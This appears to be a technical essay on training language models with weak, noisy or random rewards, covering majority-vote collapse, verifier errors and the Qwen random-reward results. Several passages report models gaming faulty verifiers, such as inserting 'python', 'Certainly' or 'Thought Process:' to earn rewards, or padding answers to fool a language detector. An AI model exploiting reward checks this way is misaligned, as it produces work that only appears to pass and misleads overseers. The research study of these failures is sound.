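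A model with more correct knowledge can tolerate more sharpening. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), both voting and self-certainty failed under long training in every model except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics specialist, and even that model remained stable only with voting. (Qwen models need some caution as evidence, since they can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.)

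He and colleagues propose using how long a model takes to collapse to predict how much it would gain from training on true answers. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse gained more, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training. They say the test needs no true answers, but they define collapse as the point at which fewer than 1% of rewards are correct, and checking that requires true answers.

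### Why more problems can make training less stable

He and colleagues found that training a model by voting became less stable with more problems, although more training data usually makes a model more reliable. They used sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, with 600 updates in each case. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and failed with 512 or more. Even when they chose 32 problems for which nearly all the initial votes were wrong, the model did not collapse, and it improved on other tests. They suggest that a model can memorize answers to a few problems through small, local changes, whereas training on a large set changes its behaviour everywhere.

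A small training set may not always prevent the decline. When Jin and colleagues trained directly on 279 programming problems with confidence rewards, the decline was slower but still occurred.

Ding attributes the effect to a shared direction in the weights, common to many problems. Moving the weights in this direction makes one answer, or kind of answer, more likely on every problem. An example would be a general bias towards answering A.

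Suppose the model gives A with probability 0.6 on half of the problems and 0.4 on the other half. The formula for three attempts gives pushes of +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel. If chance in sampling shifts the probabilities to about 0.65 and 0.45, the pushes become +0.068 and −0.025, which on average favour A and make the shift larger. If the model had started at 0.9 and 0.1, the same shift would have given about 0.92 and 0.12, with pushes of +0.062 and −0.080, which reduce the shift. A shared bias grows when the probabilities are between about 0.21 and 0.79 and shrinks when they are outside that range.

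Training is therefore a race. The model becomes surer of its answer to a particular problem mainly when that problem comes up, but every problem can strengthen the shared bias. With more problems, each one takes longer to leave the uncertain range, and the bias has more time to grow. Ding estimates the critical number of problems as

*N* ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²*G*)

where λ is how strongly the shared direction affects each problem, δ is the size of the accidental shift that starts the process, and *G* measures how much the bias can grow before the model becomes confident. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter. In one set of simulations the number was about 536. Above it, the model gave the same answer to every problem and its accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. The closeness to He and colleagues' threshold means little, because Ding chose the value of λ.

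Ding then tested the explanation on a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The network had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. It trained briefly on true answers, then on majority votes. One version had to reverse its answer whenever the two halves of the input were swapped, so no change to its weights could push all its answers the same way. None of this version's 168 runs collapsed, but 335 of 336 did when Ding added a strong shared bias. In an ordinary version, collapse became more common with more problems and with lower initial confidence, as the theory predicts.

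This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse, but the theory was much worse at predicting how often. Ding's main method used measurements of the networks from before voting began and predicted an average collapse rate of 46%, but the actual rate was 71%. The method ranked the risks well, giving a run that collapsed a higher predicted risk than one that didn't in 87% of comparisons. But it was right only 71% of the time about whether most runs with a given setup and number of problems would collapse, and always answering "yes" would have been right 73% of the time. In one confident network, the theory allowed almost no growth in the bias, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

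Some of these errors arose because the connections between problems changed as the networks learned. Networks also have more than one shared direction. Ding added a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced, which stopped the network from giving one answer to everything. Its accuracy still fell to chance because it settled on another arbitrary rule that kept the answers balanced.

Unlike Ding, Wilson and colleagues tested a pretrained language model, and their measurements suggest how training could succeed early and collapse later. Over nine updates, the errors from wrong votes had an average cosine similarity of 0.03 between updates, compared with 0.40 for updates based on true answers. The errors therefore mostly cancelled, but they built up slightly faster than random errors would have. A small shared error could grow into a collapse over hundreds of updates, though these runs were too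 short to show whether it does.

### When checking is easier than solving

A reward doesn't have to rely on agreement if answers are easier to check than to find. In the number game Countdown, a player might have to make 52 from 4, 7 and 8. Finding 7 × 8 − 4 takes some searching, but checking it takes only two calculations. He and colleagues had models write solutions and then judge them in response to a separate prompt, which worked better than rewarding low entropy. After about 200 updates, the judgements became less accurate as the models found wrong solutions that they accepted. Accuracy then recovered while the models' true success rate kept rising.

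Although the model judged its own answers, He and colleagues count the verdict as an external reward. The method worked because judging a solution was easier than producing one, but it still depended on the model's ability. A base model (one without instruction training) failed to learn with one of the two judging prompts, while an instruction-trained version learned with both and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. A calculator, a compiler or a program that checks formal proofs would be a more independent judge, because its verdict doesn't change when the model's judgments do.

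*JURY-RL* (2026) combines the two approaches by selecting an answer by vote and rewarding it only if a formal proof confirms it. When there is no proof, rewarding the popular answer anyway would bring back the errors of voting, but giving every attempt 0 would leave GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from.

*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) uses a second language model to grade the first model's answers. The reward is the average log-probability that the second model assigns to the tokens of an answer. The first model can't raise this reward merely by making its answers more consistent with each other, and the method also works for open-ended requests, where it is hard to take a majority vote among answers. But a likely answer is not always correct, and two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

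### Whether a self-generated reward is an evaluation

Votes and confidence scores are evaluations by Sutton and Barto's test, because they depend on what the model did and rank some attempts above others. However, they rank attempts by agreement or certainty, not by correctness.

A verifier can provide more information than a vote among the model's own answers. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.7, and answers it gives with that probability are right 70% of the time. A verifier's verdict on A would then provide about 0.88 bits. A vote among thousands of attempts would provide almost none, since anyone who knew the model's probabilities could have predicted that A would win.

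The vote is still useful for training because it shows which answer the model gives most often, which no single attempt can show. Training on that answer makes the model more likely to give it in each later attempt. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that training can also help the model apply what it gets right on some problems to others. In both cases the model already had the knowledge, mostly from text whose writers had worked out the answers or looked them up.

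Like the action prediction error in mice, majority voting strengthens whatever the learner already favours. Someone who thinks learning requires evaluation can count majority voting as evaluation, but must then accept that evaluation can strengthen a mistake as readily as a correct answer.

Training on agreement also makes agreement less informative. When a model could easily give many different answers, a majority for one is some evidence that that answer is right. After enough sharpening, all 64 attempts agree on every question, including the ones the model gets wrong.

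## Rare and mistaken rewards

A verifier that has the right answer avoids the errors of a majority vote, but the model still gets a reward only when it succeeds. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time and GRPO samples a group of eight attempts. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. In the other 92% of groups, every attempt receives a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing.

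Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rate or Fate?* how the speed of learning depends on the success rate. In their simplified model of GRPO with a perfect verifier, the probability of success *p* rises at a speed proportional to [*p*(1 − *p*)]^1.5. Learning is therefore about 127 times slower at a success rate of 1% than at 50%, and it never starts at exactly 0%.

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that the extra weight GRPO gives to rare successes can also go to lucky guesses. Suppose a model reasons its way to the answer of a four-option question in 10% of attempts and guesses in the rest. Lucky guesses then make up 22.5% of all attempts and receive more than two-thirds of the rewards.

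### Easier tasks and marks for steps

Suppose a task has five steps, and the model gets each one right 40% of the time. It completes all five in 0.4⁵, or about 1%, of its attempts. If it practises a single step, 98% of its groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. Mastering that step raises its success rate on the whole task to 2.6%, and mastering a second raises it to 6.4%.

When training starts with easier tasks, the developers supply information about which tasks are within reach and which of them prepare the model for harder ones. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* uses a simple version, in which the model tries each problem 16 times before training and the researchers keep only the problems it solved between 1 and 15 times. This avoids wasted attempts, but the model can learn to solve the problems it never solved only if what it learns from the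 others carries over. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) selects problems by how much the model can learn from them, and *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) reformulates hard problems so that the model can start learning from them.

A developer can instead keep the full task and reward each step. This requires a person or system that can recognize a correct step, which an answer key can't do. *Cliff* (2026) uses a teacher model to judge a student model's reasoning and bases the step rewards on the first mistake. The teacher's verdicts agreed with an automatic answer checker 85% to 90% of the time. In some disagreements, the answer was right but the teacher rejected the reasoning, which an answer checker can't evaluate. Agreement was lower with a weaker teacher, so some disagreements were probably the teacher's mistakes.

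Rewards for individual steps can also mislead a model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), an October survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a model trained with a process reward model, which scores each step. When the researchers reworded the trained model's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so much of the gain had come from style. In another study, a small model trained on such scores fell from 71% to 31% on school mathematics problems. Using the scores only when every attempt had failed avoided this drop.

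### Treating a missed goal as a different success

Suppose the robot has to reach one room out of a hundred, and its early trips end in random rooms. About 99 in 100 of those trips get no reward. But a trip that ended in room 7 is still a good example of how to reach room 7. Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, relabels the trip as if the room it reached had been the goal and trains the robot on it as a success.

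The extra information comes from the robot's record of where it ended up. The robot needs a policy that takes the goal as an input to use this information, so that practice at reaching room 7 can help it reach room 8. Pignatelli and colleagues count the method as a contribution to credit assignment, although the original paper doesn't use that term.

Relabelling helps less if the robot never gets far from its charger, because it then learns only about nearby rooms. A curiosity reward could encourage it to go further. Relabelling also needs outcomes that could sensibly have been goals, and a particular program crash is unlikely to be one.

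### Learning from error messages

The crash may still produce an error message, such as "division by zero, line 73", that contains much more information than a reward of 0.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use such messages to assign credit to individual tokens. The model writes a program, the program fails, and the model then reads the task again with the error message added. Without writing anything new, it recalculates the probability of each token in its original program. The advantage of a token is

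log(probability with the feedback / probability without it)

In one example, a model wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback was that it should leave out *n*. Suppose the model originally gave the "+ 1" token that caused the mistake a probability of 0.9, and gives it 0.1 after reading the feedback. The token's advantage is then log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. Tokens unrelated to the mistake keep roughly the same probability, so their advantages are close to 0. The model is then trained to match the second set of probabilities without seeing the feedback. This is called self-distillation because the model serves as its own teacher.

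Hübotter and colleagues tested the method on 131 recent competitive programming problems, using half of each problem's software tests in training and all of them for the final score. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Part of the benefit came from assigning credit more precisely. But the method still beat GRPO when they averaged the advantages into one number for the whole answer, so the messages also helped.

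With self-distillation, a model can learn before it has ever succeeded, which is especially important when rewards are rare. Hübotter and colleagues chose nine problems that the untrained model would solve less than 3% of the time even with 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, self-distillation found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for sampling repeatedly from the unchanged model and 35.6% for keeping the feedback in a long conversation. One problem was solved only by self-distillation, after 321 attempts. The model reached solutions through many small corrections, because reading the feedback was seldom enough. On 78% of the hard problems, its initial accuracy was zero even with the feedback.

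The method's performance depends on how well the model can interpret feedback, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter model it did worse than GRPO. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tried the same approach on programs for graphics processors and found that adding feedback from running the code lowered the score from 30.4% to 26.3%. The paper suggests that the feedback may add little where rewards are already detailed, as in this task, though smaller models or harder problems might benefit more.

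### How random errors shrink the signal

Verifiers also make mistakes. A checker that compares text may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". This is a false negative, a right answer that gets no reward. Software tests may pass a program that fails on inputs they don't cover, which is a false positive, a wrong answer that gets rewarded. The false negative rate is the share of right answers that the verifier rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts.

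Suppose these rates are 0.1 and 0.3, and the errors are random. A right answer then earns an average of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and a wrong one earns 0.1. Only the difference matters for learning, because a baseline removes whatever all answers have in common. The difference is

*J* = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

which here is 0.6. With a perfect verifier it would be 1.

In the four-door example, a perfect reward raised the correct door's score by an average of 0.1875 on the first trial. With the faulty verifier, the robot picks the correct door a quarter of the time and earns 0.7 on average, which contributes 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.131. Three-quarters of the time it picks a wrong door and earns 0.1 on average, which takes away 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.019. The result is 0.1125, exactly 0.6 times the original. (Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, adds another factor but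 doesn't change the direction.)

If *J* is 0, right and wrong answers receive the same reward on average, and the updates cancel as they do with a constant reward. If *J* is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average, and training makes the model worse. Rad and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python programs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems.

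| False positive rate | False negative rate | *J* | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

In the two rows with a *J* of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain this. At the model's starting accuracy, the rewards would have a standard deviation of about 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so the same difference of 0.3 would produce an update less than half as large with false positives.

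False positives are especially troublesome when successes are rare. If a model is right 1% of the time and the verifier accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, about 91% of rewards go to wrong answers. About 60% of groups of eight attempts contain a rewarded answer, although only 8% contain a right one. *J*, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, is still 0.9, and the average update still points in the right direction, but the model needs many more attempts for the mistaken rewards to average out.

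According to Rad and colleagues' theory, a model trained for long enough with any positive *J* would do as well as one trained with perfect rewards. Their runs of 1,410 updates were too short to test this. If developers add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from where it started, the theory predicts that accuracy will settle at a level that depends on *J*, and further training won't close the gap. Gupta and Joshi cite a study with such a penalty and a fixed amount of training, in which random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

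### Why some models tolerate more errors

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for some questions, rewarding every wrong answer to them and no right ones. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Reversing 40% leaves a *J* of 0.2, so the model should have learned more slowly, and it roughly did. With 50% reversed, *J* is 0, and the model didn't learn.

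Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, collapsed with only 30% of the questions reversed. *J* was 0.4, twice as high as in the run where Qwen succeeded, so the model must matter too. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that models already strong at a task tolerate faulty rewards much better than models weak at it. In a strong model the errors may largely cancel out, as they did with the wrong votes that Wilson and colleagues studied.

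*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* offers some evidence for what goes wrong in the weaker models. Llama's training reward rose almost identically however many answer labels were wrong, which suggests that it was memorizing the wrong answers along with the right ones. Its written reasoning often didn't support its answer. After the researchers trained a small Llama model on more mathematics and on worked reasoning, it could learn from noisy rewards that it couldn't learn from before.

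Some claims that learning systems tolerate mistaken rewards are exaggerated. Bridgewater (2026), an investment firm that publishes research on AI, reports that training data that earlier work described as 100% incorrect contained many correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that, after the researchers rechecked the labels, wrong answers taken from the model's own mistakes lowered performance by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the labels and by 9.8 points when they made up all of them. These errors aren't random, because they favour answers the model was already likely to give.

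### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random verifier errors with errors that follow a rule. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where they could check every answer exactly, and deliberately added errors to the verifier. The table gives the share of problems that Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved on the first attempt, which started at about 21%.

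| Error added to the verifier | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% |

The verifier that rewarded "python" was probably very accurate at first. Suppose 5% of a model's attempts contain the word, all of them wrong, and 20% of the other attempts are right. The false positive rate is then about 6%, and *J* is 0.94. But attempts with the word always earn a reward of 1, while the others average 0.2, so training makes the word more common. As it spreads, the false positive rate rises towards 1 and *J* falls towards 0.

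Random false positives don't have this effect, even at a rate of 50%. At that rate, every wrong method earns an average reward of 0.5, but a right method still earns 1, so no wrong method becomes the best way to earn rewards. The error rate before training doesn't show whether the errors are random or favour something the model can learn to do more often.

"Certainly" did less harm than "python" because the model usually solved the problem correctly after starting with "Certainly", whereas with "python" it wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output. Once nearly every attempt contained "Certainly", all rewards were equal and learning stalled.

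Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that attempts containing a trigger would have had under a perfect verifier. It is positive if those attempts tend to be better than the rest. They trained another model, OLMo3-7B, with 51 different three-word triggers, including these four:

| Trigger | Share of attempts before training | Conditional advantage | Solved at the end |
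|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Both "reason step by" and "Let me verify" were associated with worse answers. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was rarer, and the model learned to solve the problems before the phrase could spread. Phrases associated with good answers became more common along with those answers and left the model stuck at middling accuracy.

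Another experiment separates the pattern of errors from their rate even more clearly. One verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, whether too high or too low. A second accepted near misses only on one side of the right answer, so it made fewer errors at the start. Yet it produced worse results, probably because it consistently pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

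False negatives are usually less dangerous because the model can learn to avoid them while still getting the answer right. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misclassify them. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

Occasional access to a perfect verifier helps. Using one on every tenth update prevented most of the stalling, but preventing the "python" collapse required one on every second update. Even then, the model usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. This makes sense because once every attempt contains the trigger, the faulty verifier gives them all the same reward and only the perfect one has any influence.

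### How far the finding extends

Egashira and colleagues inserted their errors by hand into one simple task. They got the same pattern with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model, but real verifiers have several faults at once. Models also don't always exploit a fault. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the fault that ruined the other models didn't harm it. In other runs, models didn't learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

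*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied naturally occurring errors in software tests that sometimes passed faulty programs. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, yet the share of false positives didn't grow during training. Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate tests by only 0.20.

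Other natural verifiers have failed much as the artificial ones did. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model verifier that accepted answers because they sounded like the start of some reasoning. The model trained on its verdicts soon produced "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. With another language model verifier, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A developer might catch such faults by testing the verifier in advance, but a check on the model's early answers could miss them, because the model may rarely trigger them until training has begun.

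The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, most used mathematics problems, and several important results came from a single run. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifier errors in long tasks with many actions, such as repairing software over dozens of turns. For such tasks, researchers have only audited the verifiers. In one audit of tasks sampled from a standard set, an automated attacker found a faulty repair that passed the tests in 28.5% of the tasks.

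## Training on random or constant rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points when trained on correct ones. A verifier that assigns rewards at random, with even odds, rewards half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. Its *J* is 0, so its rewards carry no information about which answers are right. This result is the hardest case for the view that learners use evaluation to determine what to adjust, because most of the improvement seemed to need no evaluation.

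The result did not carry over to several other model families. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and eventually made it worse.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that rewards set by independent coin tosses give a model no information about correctness. Training would go the same way if the answer key were replaced with a false one, so any gain must come from the model, its prompts and the training rule.

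### How a coin toss can change a model

Suppose GRPO compares two answers to a question, one right and one wrong, and a coin toss decides each answer's reward. Half the time the rewards are equal and nothing changes. A quarter of the time the right answer gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong one −1, and a quarter of the time it is the other way round. Each answer's average advantage is zero, as it is with a constant reward, but the updates in any single training run depend on chance.

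A chance pattern in random rewards can affect a model's answers across a whole test, because the model uses the same weights for every question. Some models answer a question correctly and then invent another one, and a program that extracts the final answer may take a number from the invented question instead. If the rewards happen to favour attempts that stopped after the first answer, the model may learn to stop there on every question. Its score then jumps, although its arithmetic is no better.

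The opposite accident is just as likely, but a model that starts at 10% can lose at most 10 points and can gain up to 90, so the average over many runs could still rise. This might explain occasional large gains from a low starting score, but it doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved so readily. Researchers have proposed three reasons why helpful accidents might be more likely for that model.

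### Clipping

Shao and colleagues attributed the effect to clipping, which limits the benefit GRPO gives for changing a token's probability. With the usual setting of 0.2, raising the probability above 1.2 times its old value or lowering it below 0.8 times that value brings no further benefit.

These limits affect likely and unlikely tokens differently. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token has a probability of 0.85, which gives limits of 0.68 and 1.02. A probability cannot exceed 1, so clipping can stop this token's probability from falling but never from rising. For a token at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and either can apply. Over many updates with random rewards, the model should come to favour what it was already likely to write, which should raise its score if its likely answers are mostly right.

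*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with and without clipping. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected only about one token in a thousand, and Chen and colleagues calculate that the rest of the training signal was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping.

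Clipping made the model more confident, while the model trained without it became less confident. Scores could improve in either case, so greater confidence can't be the whole explanation. Clipping also kept training stable. Without it, a Llama model trained on a stronger model's answers improved from 65.6% to 76.6% in its first 100 updates, then collapsed at around update 150.

### Test questions in the training data

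Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had memorized benchmark answers, so they gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of questions released after Qwen2.5, Qwen completed none of the questions exactly and answered 2% correctly. This is strong evidence that Qwen's pretraining data included many MATH-500 questions with their answers.

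The prompt format also made Qwen's gain look larger than it was. The model did much worse when Wu and colleagues wrapped the questions in a chat template, which it had not seen in pretraining. Much of the apparent gain from training only recovered the score it could already reach without the template.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions, squares and cubes, and trained Qwen on 700 of them at a time. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards gave small, unreliable gains on five-step problems, and these gains mostly disappeared on ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

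They conclude that random rewards help Qwen retrieve answers it has memorized. But the new problems differed from MATH-500 in other ways too. An answer such as 8586.00036544592 requires a long, error-free calculation, so better habits of reasoning or presentation may help less than they would on a competition problem. Memorized answers also don't guarantee a gain. Chen and colleagues found no comparable improvement in the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may have been trained on the same test questions.

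### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues argue that strong models can benefit from random rewards because they give fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger model improved on MATH-500 with random rewards, although ordinary Llama models get worse. This improvement doesn't rule out memorization, because both the original Llama and the stronger model showed signs of having seen the test. With harder training problems, this Llama model and QwQ-32B still improved, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fluctuated without improving much.

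Their mathematical argument explains less than these experiments do. It measures how much of the push towards right answers a model loses when random rewards replace correct ones. In a group of *G* attempts with *n* right answers, the average loss is

*n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*

With 16 attempts, this loss is 4 if eight are right and 3 if twelve are right. These numbers equal the whole push that correct rewards would have given, because random rewards give an average push of zero in both cases. The stronger model loses less only because it had less to gain. A weaker model with only four right attempts also loses 3. The formula may help explain why strong models train more smoothly, but it doesn't show where an improvement comes from.

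Oertell and colleagues found in their experiments that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. They attribute the reported gains to details of the training methods and the tests.

### Identical answers and identical rewards

Mao and colleagues tested whether the quality of a model's answers explained its gain. If it did, two models trained on the same answers with the same rewards should improve equally. They compared two published checkpoints, or saved copies, of the open model OLMo 2. The first was saved at the end of pretraining on 3.9 trillion tokens, mostly from the web. The second was trained on 5 billion more tokens in mid-training, a later stage that uses more carefully chosen data, including school mathematics problems.

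Each checkpoint wrote four answers to each of 500 arithmetic word problems. Mao and colleagues assigned rewards by coin toss, then trained both checkpoints on both sets of answers, without clipping. They repeated this 16 times with new answers and new coin tosses, and tested the models on 200 other problems.

| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Mean gain | Runs gaining over 10 points | Best final score |
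|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 0 of 16 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 3 of 16 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 2 of 16 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 6 of 16 | 57.0% |

The best scores are much higher than the averages. One run of the mid-training checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80.0% on answers written by the weaker checkpoint, but without that run the mean gain in its row would be 0.4 points instead of 4.5.

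The experiment shows fairly clearly that the two checkpoints respond differently to the same material. On answers from the pretraining checkpoint, the mid-training checkpoint's score rose or fell by an average of 13.6 points, compared with 1.8 points for the pretraining checkpoint. This was the only one of six planned comparisons that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The evidence that the mid-training checkpoint also improves more is weaker.

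A bigger problem is that the original scores depended heavily on how the models presented and finished their answers. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything a model wrote after starting a new question, the pretraining checkpoint's initial score was 41.5% instead of 2.5%, while the mid-training checkpoint's was 14.5%. Under this scoring, random rewards lowered the pretraining checkpoint's score to between 21% and 29% and raised the mid-training checkpoint's to between 38% and 39%. The mid-training checkpoint therefore improved considerably on average, but it finished slightly below the pretraining checkpoint's initial score.

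### How far training can take a model

Mao and colleagues use the term reachability for how far a model can improve from its present state, given limits on the training method, the information supplied and the amount of training. Formally, it is the highest average score that any permitted method can reach:

Reach(θ₀) = max over permitted methods of E[score after training from θ₀]

Here θ₀ is the starting checkpoint, and E is the average over randomness in training. The average gain from random rewards is a lower bound on how much the model could improve without information about which answers are right.

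A model's current score can be a poor guide to how much further training can improve it. Two OLMo checkpoints from early in pretraining both scored 3.5% on the word problems. After training with correct rewards, one averaged 5.3% over four runs, with a best score of 8.5%, while the other averaged 31.1%, with a best of 55.0%.

Mao and colleagues describe three stages. Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised the score by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards by 4.3. Early in mid-training, random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points, mostly because four of eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The researchers call models at this stage autodidactic, or self-taught.

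That name fits only some of the mid-training checkpoints. Mao and colleagues ran twelve checkpoints eight times each with random rewards, and the mean gain for each checkpoint ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. The average across all 96 runs was about 3.7 points. Only 15 runs ended at 50% or above, although 35 had reached that level at some point. With correct rewards, 45 of 48 runs from the same checkpoints ended above 90%.

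The results also depended on the prompts. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens during training but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Scores started at 20.5% and ended between 0% and 68.5% across 32 runs, with a mean of 17.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, every final score was between 14.5% and 23.0%. The instruction seems to activate the model's habits for mathematics, which random updates can then strengthen or damage.

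### Setting every advantage to 1

A reward can also be uninformative because it never varies. In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026), Xiong, Zhou and colleagues had models answer mathematics questions and gave every answer, right or wrong, an advantage of 1. They then trained the models with ordinary rewards. They compare the first phase to the days when Tolman's rats explored a maze without food.

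The table gives the average score on six mathematics tests, in percent.

| Model | Before training | Constant advantage | Rewards only | Constant advantage, then rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

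Every model improved when trained with a constant advantage, but the Llama gains probably have a lot to do with how the models present their answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 8B model's score rose from 23.0% to 64.4%. Its initial score probably understated its ability, because the 3B model initially scored 45.6%, and a larger model of the same family should not do so much worse.

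The Qwen gains are small and depend on very few questions. The 3B model's average rose by 2.7 points, of which about 2.1 came from five more right answers on the 40-question AMC23. Most of the 7B model's gain came from four more right answers on the 2024 AIME, which has 30 questions.

The preliminary phase added 0.4 to 3.1 points to the final result. If the models that went through both phases trained for 500 steps in each, as the listed settings suggest, they also had twice as much training as the models that received only rewards.

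Xiong and colleagues also tested models that operate computer and phone screens. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 62.2% to 71.8% at finding the right place to click, while a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 78.4% to 77.3%.

The comparison with latent learning is loose. A rat in a maze without food still learns where the paths lead by exploring. A model that trains on its own answers receives questions, but nothing in the outside world responds to what it writes, so it can't learn about an environment as the rat does. It can still change how it uses its existing knowledge, as it does when it learns from its own majority vote.

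### What the theorem assumes

Xiong and colleagues also offer a proof that training with a constant advantage improves a model. It involves the current policy and the reference policy used in the KL penalty, usually a copy of the model from before training. With clipping at 0.2, the best policy under their training objective gives each token a probability of

min(1.2 × current probability, τ × reference probability)

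where τ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. They prove that this policy is at least as good as the reference, provided that better tokens have gained more probability relative to the reference than worse ones have.

This condition assumes most of what needs explaining. Suppose a model chooses between a good token and a bad one, each with a probability of 0.5 under the reference. At the start of training, the current policy is the same as the reference, and the formula leaves it unchanged. If the current policy has already moved to 0.6 for the good token, the formula gives 0.52, which is better than the reference, as the theorem guarantees, but worse than the policy before the update. If chance has instead moved the good token to 0.4, the formula gives 0.48, which is worse than the reference.

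The theorem therefore doesn't explain how a model starts to improve or why it would continue. Real training takes small steps instead of jumping to the best policy under the formula, but the formula favors good tokens over bad ones only because of the assumption.

### Choosing the best run

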